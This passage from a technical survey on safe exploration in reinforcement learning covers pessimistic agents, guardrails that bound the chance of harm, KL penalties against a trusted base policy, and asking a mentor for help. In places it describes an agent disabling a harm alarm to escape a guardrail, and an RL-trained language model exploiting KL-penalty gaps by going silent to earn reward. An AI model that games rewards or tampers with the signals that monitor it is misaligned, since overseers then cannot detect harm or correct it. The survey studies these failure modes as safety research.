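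Majumdar and colleagues tested KBSE on seven simulated control tasks. The table gives the number of violations during training and the minimum probability of safety they calculated for the learned policy. The last column gives the point in training by which 90 per cent of the violations had occurred.

| Task | Violations in training | Calculated safety probability | 90% of violations by |
|---|---|---|---|
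| Pendulum | 4,211 | 0.643 | 82% of training |
| Mountain car | 342 | 0.572 | 82% |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 0.972 | 7% |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 0.958 | 69% |
| Walker | 7,289 | 0.915 | 27% |
| Ant | 105,113 | 0.729 | 53% |
| Humanoid | 923 | 0.872 | 21% |

If violations occurred at a constant rate, 90 per cent of them would occur in the first 90 per cent of training. By that standard, safety improved only a little on the pendulum and the mountain car, while most violations on the inverted pendulum occurred very early.

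Majumdar and colleagues compared KBSE with four methods that adjust a penalty for violations during training. KBSE's final policies had no violations in five of the seven tasks. In two of those five, the walker and the ant, the final policies of all four other methods still had violations. But the researchers do not report the other methods' violations during training, so the results do not show whether KBSE explores more safely.

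The calculated probabilities may also be too high. The proof requires a limit on the average rise that holds in every state, but the printed formula takes the smallest value over all states instead of the largest. If the program uses the same formula, it could miss the most dangerous states.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the maintenance agent has finally learned a good shield and completes 300 trials without harm. If every trial independently causes harm with the same probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

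(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent. For 30,000 it is 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. (The previous section gave 368 tries for a limit of 1 per cent because it used a two-sided interval, which is stricter.)

Even a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 commands a day would destroy something every ten days on average. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. A clean record is also weak evidence that the next run of the same length will be clean. After 300 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the harm rate is about 1 in 100, and at that rate the next 300 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harm.

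Prior knowledge can give a lower estimate of the failure probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) considers robots whose data never include a catastrophic failure. It combines this clean record with the most pessimistic belief that fits what engineers already know. Suppose they are 80 per cent confident that failure is impossible in a certain state and have no other information. After n clean runs, the highest expected failure probability consistent with this is about 0.085/n, or roughly 1 in 3,500 after 300 runs. This figure is an average, not an upper limit, and it depends heavily on the initial 80 per cent.

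ADVICE relaxes its shield on much weaker evidence. It compares the latest episodes with a longer period to adjust how many of the five nearest examples must be safe before it allows an action. In one training run that Bethell and colleagues describe, the longer period was ten episodes, and the shield became more permissive once all ten had passed without a violation. The approximation 3/n is too rough for ten episodes, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the chance of a violation per episode.

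The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and representative. Running the same harmless command 30,000 times on one server may provide little more evidence than running it once. Suppose 29,990 of the agent's 30,000 commands restarted services and ten deleted volumes. The overall limit is 1 in 10,000, but the limit for deletions is 26 per cent. If an update makes the agent delete volumes more often, the overall limit no longer applies.

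Learning changes the agent's behaviour all the time. Earlier trials would still be useful if the risk could change only slightly between versions, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues restrict the size of each update for this reason. Their limit on the new policy's failure probability includes this allowance for the change:

Allowance = √(2δ) × γ ÷ (1 − γ)² × largest one-step change in risk

Here δ is the maximum size of an update. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is about 1,400 times the largest one-step change. If the new policy's choices change the estimated risk by 0.1 percentage points in even one state, the allowance is 1.4, which is higher than any possible probability of failure. The critic's deliberate overestimation can offset some of this, but a lack of recorded failures under the old policy may not guarantee anything about the new one.

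The environment can change even if the agent does not. After a software upgrade, a command that was harmless 30,000 times may delete a directory that now holds customer data. The earlier trials were run on the old system, so the count has to start again. After one harmless trial on the new system, the upper limit on the harm rate is 95 per cent.

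## Does assuming the worst protect against dangers nobody has described?

An agent can avoid a danger that is new to everyone, and so missing from records of past harm, if it takes seriously the possibility that an unfamiliar action is disastrous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described that event to it. Their agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power.

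### How a pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models. Each is a hypothesis that gives the odds of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment does not have to be an MDP, and it needs no resets. A prior assigns each world-model a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every observation the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours models that predicted the observation well. It then chooses a policy in four steps:

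1. Rank the world-models by weight.
2. Keep the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
4. Follow the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose the maintenance agent is considering a clean-up command and has three world-models:

| World-model | Weight | Daily reward if it runs the command | Daily reward if it waits |
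|---|---|---|---|
| The command removes temporary files | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The command destroys customer data | 0.07 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The full disk will soon corrupt the data | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximised expected reward would run the command, because 0.93 is more than 0.873, and would accept a 7 per cent chance of destroying the data. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β:

- At β = 0.85, the first model is enough on its own, and the agent runs the command.
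- At β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models. Running the command could earn nothing, while waiting earns at least 0.9, so the agent refuses.
- At β = 0.98, it keeps all three. Both choices could now earn nothing, so the agent leaves the decision to a mentor.

The agent refuses the command at β = 0.95, but it would run it if a log entry ruled out the second model, because the first model's weight would then be 0.90/0.93, or about 0.97.

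### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. In the theorem, an event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the agent's own history and latest action match one of them. "The agent deletes an encrypted volume" is such an event. The theorem assumes the following:

- The true environment, μ, is one of the agent's world-models and has a prior weight w(μ) above zero. The mentor's policy is likewise among those the agent considers possible.
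- The agent's world-models are all those that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. The time limits allow at least linear growth, and the sum of two permitted limits is also permitted.
- A program can check whether E happens at step t within the same memory limits, and within a permitted time limit divided by t.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.

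Then for every such event E there is a constant c_E > 0 such that, for every β between 0 and 1, the following statement is true with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c_E × w(μ)):

If E ever happens, the mentor chose the action at the step when it first happens.

The condition "for all t" is inside the probability, so one guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. But Moldovan and Abbeel's probability of returning applies to each new plan separately.

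The proof has five main steps:

1. Construct a world-model μ_E that is identical to the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The limits on time and memory ensure that μ_E is among the agent's world-models. The constant c_E is its prior weight divided by w(μ).
2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions. No evidence can favour one over the other, so their weights stay in the same ratio.
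3. The weight of the true model is unlikely to collapse. Its reciprocal does not rise on average, and Doob's martingale inequality then implies that the weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value with a probability of at most 1/c.
4. The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β. Whenever the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must therefore keep μ_E.
5. While the agent keeps μ_E, any policy that would cause E now has a worst case of 0. The agent picks a policy with a better worst case, or defers to the mentor if there is none.

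The guarantee can therefore fail only if the true model's weight ever falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below, and step 3 limits the chance of that.

### Why the agent needs no definition of "bad"

The event E appears only in the proof. Nobody has to describe it to the agent, because a broad enough collection of world-models already contains a μ_E for every event that is simple enough to check. The company therefore does not have to foresee that deleting an encrypted volume might be a disaster. In one of the agent's world-models, the first such deletion ends all reward, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent acts as if that model might be true.

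The agent has an equally good reason to avoid harmless new events, such as its first restart under a new software version or its first use of a faster backup tool. It cannot tell which new events the company would welcome, so a mentor has to introduce them.

The agent cannot avoid some new situations, such as the start of its thousandth day. If the agent gives enough weight to a model in which all reward ends that day, every choice has a worst case of 0 and the agent defers. The next positive reward then rules out that model. The theorem assumes that true rewards stay above a positive minimum because the agent might otherwise defer in this way indefinitely.

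The history and the action must also determine whether an event occurs. Whether volume B holds customer data is a hidden fact, so "deletes the customer data" might not qualify as an event, while "deletes an encrypted volume" does. In the two-volume example, the theorem would protect the data by keeping the agent from deleting either volume.

### What happens after the first time

The agent loses this protection against an event E once E occurs and rewards continue, because the observations then contradict μ_E and its weight drops to zero. Suppose the administrator deletes an encrypted volume that contains only old test files. The agent then loses its strongest reason for avoiding such deletions, although the next encrypted volume may hold the customer data. "Deletes encrypted volume B" is still unprecedented, but it is a more specific event. Under a prior that favours simple models, the model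 for that event would have a lower weight, so the agent would need a higher β to take it into account.

Harmful precedents have the same effect. If the agent's history includes an outage in which one customer lost their data while the server went on earning rewards, the theorem no longer covers events that fit that description. The agent may still avoid them because they reduce its reward, but only through ordinary learning from experience.

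The exception for the mentor also covers more than it seems to. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin at every step, where heads earns 1 and tails 0.5. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. An observer will therefore eventually be 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. By the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the flip that convinces the observer, so the mentor probably will. Similarly, an agent on a server might fill a disk until it is one file short of failure, and the administrator might then save that file.

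### What the theorem takes for granted

The prior affects how much pessimism is enough. The product c_E × w(μ) in the theorem is the prior weight of μ_E. If this weight is 0.001, β = 0.95 gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.05/0.001, or −49, which guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee at the same weight requires β = 0.99999. The company cannot calculate the right β for a danger it has not thought of, because it does not know that danger's weight. It can only choose a β that covers every event above some weight.

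Having the mentor take every action for a period can help, because the weights of the true model and μ_E tend to rise together as evidence accumulates. If μ_E has a tenth of the true model's weight, its weight can rise from 0.001 to about 0.09, and β = 0.9991 is then enough. This works only if E does not happen during that period.

Small differences in weight can also reverse a decision. Suppose the second and third models in the table had weights of 0.04 and 0.06. At β = 0.95, the agent would keep the first and third models and leave out the second, in which the command destroys the data. Waiting would then have a worse worst case than running the command, so the agent would run it.

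The theorem also fails if the true environment is not among the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter note that the set of all computable models is large enough to make this assumption harmless, but an agent running on a real computer would have to use a much smaller set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) points out that the physical world is far more complex than the agent itself. One remedy is to accept a loss proportional to the distance between reality and the agent's models. This typically requires a model that is approximately right everywhere, but realistic models often break down outside particular regions, which is where an unprecedented danger is likely to lie.

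Computation is the most obvious obstacle. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it must compute the weights of enough world-models for their total to exceed β, then search for the policy with the best worst case across those models. They acknowledge that this is practical only for very simple collections of models.

Finally, too much pessimism can stop an agent from doing anything useful. At β = 0.98, the maintenance agent in the example had no acceptable choice and would have been stuck without a mentor. In experiments in 2003, Chris Gaskett found that preparing for the worst possible return did more harm than good, according to Cohen and Hutter, who cite a survey by García and Fernández. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, which values each action as if the agent will only sometimes take the worst action later. β is another compromise, because it lets the agent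 ignore the least likely disasters.

### Bounding the chance of harm before each action

A company may want to keep its existing agent and only add a check on dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to such a check, which it calls a guardrail. Like a probabilistic shield, the guardrail rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a limit C, but it starts from a set of weighted theories instead of a transition graph. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The guardrail has to limit the probability under the true theory, although nobody knows which theory that is.

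Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. An average of the members' estimates could be far too low if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate is never too low, but it may come from a member whose theory is barely plausible. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the plausible theories, and it keeps a theory if:

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all more probable theories)

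With α = 0.05 and the weights from the earlier table, the guardrail keeps the second model, because its share is 0.07/0.97 = 0.072, and leaves out the third, whose share is 0.03. Among the models it keeps, the highest estimated chance that the command destroys the data is 100 per cent, so it rejects the command. A guardrail that used the average would estimate the risk at 7 per cent and allow the command under a limit of 10 per cent.

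The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the highest estimate in the set is never below the true risk. If the second model is true and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.0035. The guardrail then keeps all three models, and it would also reject waiting.

Bengio and colleagues prove a similar result for independent samples from a fixed source. After enough samples, the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm no longer underestimates the risk. But the theorem does not specify how many samples are enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce such samples.

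They tested these guardrails on a simulated "exploding bandit". The agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The expected rewards depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits. The agent gave each of the 1,024 possible lists the same prior weight, so 95 per cent confidence would require an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

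Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate. The limit C also mattered. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

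This approach needs information about harm, and an agent might interfere with that information. Suppose one theory defines harm as the loss of customer data, and another defines it as an alarm that reports the loss. The two make identical predictions while the alarm works. If the agent disables the alarm and then deletes the data, no harm is recorded, and the evidence favours the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the alarm first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to disable the alarm. As with the precedent theorem, the protection is strongest before anything has gone wrong.

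### Why staying close to a trusted policy can fail

Developers often restrain an agent in another way, by penalising it for departing from a familiar "base" policy. They commonly train language models like this, with a base model that has learned to predict human text. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ base) = average of log(agent's probability ÷ base policy's probability) over the agent's own actions

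The agent receives an infinite penalty for taking any action that the base policy never takes. But the base policy is usually only an imitation of the people whom the developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a good imitation does not guarantee staying close to those people.

Suppose the administrator would never delete the customer volume. The imitation was trained on too few examples to rule this out, so it gives the deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always deletes the volume then has a divergence of log(1,000), or about 6.9, from the imitation, but an infinite divergence from the administrator.

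An agent that seeks reward will look for such gaps. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ:

agent's probability ∝ base policy's probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

If the deletion earns 1 more than the alternatives and λ is 0.1, the agent multiplies the odds of deletion by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the probability of deletion from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent.

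Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data hardly helps in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. When an unprecedented event occurs, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward, and its divergence from the imitator is limited by the combined length of a few short programs that describe the event, the goal and the level of reward to aim for. This limit does not depend on how the trusted people behave or on how long the agent runs afterwards.

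The proof resembles that of the precedent theorem. For each hypothesis about the administrator, there is another that agrees with it until E happens and then switches to maximising reward, so past data cannot distinguish the two. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first one's weight. The agent can therefore follow the reward-maximising policy from then on for a total KL penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural-logarithm units used above. Hypotheses in which everything changes after E make the pessimistic agent more cautious, but they allow an agent with a KL penalty to switch to maximising reward.

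More data removes some opportunities, because events that have already occurred are no longer unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly, so the developers can hardly ever relax the penalty. Some other measures of closeness are worse. With a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same event, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the administrator.

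Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and another copy of the model played the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies had a more positive tone. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Going silent used some of the budget at first, but staying silent used little more. With the larger budget, the agent also changed its line spacing to fit in more empty replies.

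A budget of 10 corresponds to a behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teaching above that of the agent with the larger budget in 89 per cent of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, although the divergence per token was lower. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that the agent still behaves like its base model.

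The experiment included only a few training runs, and the behavior it produced was rude rather than dangerous. It also did not test whether the highest-reward policies are usually simple, which the theoretical argument requires them to be. But it shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitated people would hardly ever follow.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the administrator. Suppose one hypothesis gives deletion 30 per cent and restarting 70 per cent, and another gives restarting 100 per cent. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion 0 per cent and restarting 70 per cent, and asks for help in the remaining 30 per cent of cases. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability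 than the administrator does. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the administrator. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator faithfully.

### Attempts at practical versions

A common substitute for a full set of hypotheses is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about rewards, and computes a policy that does well when the rewards are unfavourable. The agent receives no task-specific safety information. But the journal version (2025) concerns an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations after training, not safety while it learns.

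*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also uses an ensemble but averages over its members, which is never more pessimistic than taking the worst case. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to a group of k generative models, of which s are assumed to be safe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with this probability:

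average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output ÷ average of all k probabilities

The algorithm abstains if it accepts nothing after a set number of rounds. Suppose s is 2 and only one of three models would ever propose deleting the customer volume. The two lowest probabilities for the deletion are then zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the minimum over all the models, as the pessimistic imitator does over its hypotheses. The method is easy to compute but depends on the choice of models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) shows that the method becomes much less secure if an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes them.

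Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working agent that plans for the worst case (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to them. It judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. It can therefore handle some environments that no single precise model describes, if the set allows for them.

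In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two actions, which paid off 30 and 70 per cent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying action also had a small chance of costing 1,000. Ordinary Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned none. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the action that looked best:

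| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism protected the agent from a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian agent that had the right prior, the pessimistic agent was no safer when most worlds were risky. When most worlds were safe, it avoided the Bayesian agent's few catastrophes, but its median regret was about a hundred times higher. That regret, 39.6, is what an agent would lose by choosing the worse action 99 times, at 0.4 each time. Pessimism could not rule out catastrophe in risky worlds. The agent had only two actions and could not tell at the start which was the trap, so even its first choice could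 be disastrous. Aryal and colleagues have so far implemented only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing states.

A more ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another AI's actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal safety argument for the predictor. They would train it to approximate a Bayesian average over explanations of its data, without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. The guardrail compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds from abstaining. If the risk is 5 per cent with the action and 1 per cent without it, the odds are about 5.2 times higher with the action, a difference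 of 1.65 in log-odds. The guardrail blocks the action if this difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

Their proof limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose many coordinated errors hide harm. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, and one such mistake is enough for the maintenance agent to delete the wrong volume. The guardrail also uses an average estimate of harm, so a plausible but unlikely warning may not be enough to stop the deletion.

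## How much does asking for help achieve, and how often must the agent ask?

A pessimistic agent hands a decision to its mentor when every choice might be disastrous. This works only if the mentor has time to answer, and an agent that asked before every action wouldn't save anyone work. Theorists therefore study whether an agent can stay safe while the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. It can, but only if it also learns something about other situations from each answer.

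### Rare questions are not enough in general

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each action a probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and learns only from the mentor's answers. For any agent whose questions become rare, Plaut et al. construct environments in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does if the run is long enough.

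In their construction, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Either action can be the safe one, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

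Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess there and chooses the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. If the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000 wrong actions, these risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

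Asking more questions does not help as long as they remain rare, because the environment can have more sections. The sections must still be far fewer than the steps, since narrower sections make wrong actions less dangerous. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong on every step would have at least a 61 per cent chance of survival. If questions are rare, some number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps always makes catastrophe nearly certain.

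### What makes an answer useful elsewhere

The positive result depends on two main assumptions. One is local generalisation, which limits the extra risk of reusing the mentor's answer from another state:

difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ L × distance between the states

If L is 0.1 and two states are 0.01 apart, copying the answer from one to the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. Whether this holds depends on how distance is measured. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two must be far apart under a suitable measure. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far its current state is from those it has asked about.

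Local generalisation is not enough, because the environments in the impossibility proof satisfy it. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. For example, suppose the administrator deletes every log older than a certain number of days, and the agent has to work out that number. Each answer from the administrator narrows the range of possible numbers. In the impossibility proof, however, the mentor's answers can form any combination across the sections.

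The VC dimension is a standard measure of this complexity. It is the largest number of states for which the class contains every combination of yes-or-no answers. For the rule about logs, the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule deletes a newer log and keeps an older one. In the impossibility proof, it equals the number of sections. The positive theorem requires either a finite VC dimension and states that are not too concentrated in a few places, or a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits a learner's mistakes even if an adversary picks the states.

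A learnable class is not enough by itself either. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to learn the rule without making a single mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible for some simple classes.

### Following a learner in familiar states

The algorithm in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar states:

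1. The learner proposes an action for the present state.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on its list in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is none within a distance ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the answer to the list.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks on a small random share of steps, and the learner uses these answers to improve its predictions.

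Step 2 compares the present state only with states in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If the maintenance agent wants to delete a log, for instance, it is no help that the mentor once chose to keep a very similar one. When the agent does depart from what the mentor would have done, local generalisation limits the added risk to L × ε. The total added risk is therefore at most:

number of wrong actions × L × ε

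A longer run gives the learner more chances to be wrong, but the agent can plan for this by choosing a smaller ε at the start. The table shows how the bounds change for states described by a single number, with L = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Planned steps | Questions | Wrong actions | Highest added risk of each | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32,000 | 32 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
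| 100 million | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

When the agent plans a longer run, the total risk shrinks because the risk of each wrong action falls faster than the number of wrong actions grows. This is much stronger than a falling average, since even a low average risk can add up to near certainty over a long run. Within each run, though, the total risk still accumulates as the agent keeps acting.

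Avoiding catastrophe is not the same as doing useful work, so Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reward in multichain MDPs, where some choices are irreversible. They treat the risk of an action, roughly, as the chance that it leads to worse states than the mentor's action would have. A departure from the mentor's course can cost at most 1 unit of reward per step for the rest of the run. This gives a simple bound:

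Regret ≤ (T + 1) × total added risk

For a million steps and a total added risk of 3.2 per cent, regret is at most about 32,000, or 0.032 per step. That average shrinks towards zero in longer runs. The agent needs no resets, and there can be infinitely many states. It also needs no definition of catastrophe, because its behaviour depends only on the mentor's answers. The guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalisation.

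### The cost of a complicated environment

The number of questions grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions, or independent numbers, needed to describe a state. The table gives the results for a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column assumes that each answer takes the mentor half a minute.

| Dimensions | Questions | Share of steps | Mentor's time |
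|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 260 hours |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 830 hours |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 2,600 hours |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 4,400 hours |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on 53 per cent of its steps, and answering would take one person over two working years. The bound on the total added risk happens to follow the same formula, so it is also 53 per cent, which is too high to guarantee safety. Bringing both figures down to 1 per cent would take 100 million steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ steps in ten.

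This is because the agent has to collect answers throughout the space of possible states. Covering a line at intervals of a tenth of its length takes about ten points, but covering a ten-dimensional cube just as densely takes about ten billion. The same problem arises in environments where every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in that setting in 2012.

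These are worst-case bounds, and an agent that meets only a few kinds of situation might need to ask far fewer questions. A server may produce hundreds of measurements, but only three or four of them might determine which commands are safe. Describing states by those few would greatly reduce the number of questions, but leaving out a measurement that matters would be dangerous. Without knowing whether a volume has a backup, for example, the agent could treat the only copy of the customer data like a spare one. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded answers, so the agent does not have to collect them all itself. They acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a perfect test for unfamiliar states, and no such test exists.

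### Delegation, roll-outs and the Mentee agent

An agent needs to ask fewer questions if it starts with a short list of possible environments. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes the environment and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

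The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor. It updates its beliefs as it goes and discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

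In the example of the two storage volumes, the agent may want to delete A, but under one hypothesis A holds the customer data and the administrator would never delete it. The agent therefore delegates the decision to the administrator. If the administrator deletes A, the agent can rule out that hypothesis after asking only once.

The bound on how often the agent delegates to its advisor grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a horizon of a million steps. But the bound also grows with N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses it reaches about a million, even before other factors, so it doesn't rule out delegating at every step. The agent can still eventually do better than its advisor, because the advisor only has to choose the best action occasionally.

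In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the agent request a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and receives a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy is followed from the current state. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what they call active regret grows with √T, while the number of steps in the requested roll-outs grows only with log T. According to Plaut and colleagues, both quantities can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how harmful an irreversible action can be. Someone must also be able to produce the roll-outs without causing the harm. For the maintenance agent, this would require a faithful copy of the server, which comes close to having a model.

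The Mentee agent makes the weakest assumptions about its environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) introduced it in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They first prove that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, unless the environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever. They regard losing that ability as a severe loss of capacity.

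Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor, either about the environment or about the mentor's policy. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring falls to zero. When it does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves.

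Mentee's formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has already fallen into a trap, it is only compared with a mentor in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, since a wrong prediction could still lead it to destruction when it acts on its own.

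| Method | Environment | Help required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Any number of states, with similar states treated alike | The mentor's own action, from a learnable class of policies | Average reward approaches the mentor's over the whole run |
| Kosoy | Finite, with a finite list of hypotheses | An advisor who avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | Average reward approaches the best possible |
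| Maillard and colleagues | Finite | Harmless trials of a chosen policy | Low regret unless irreversible actions are too harmful |
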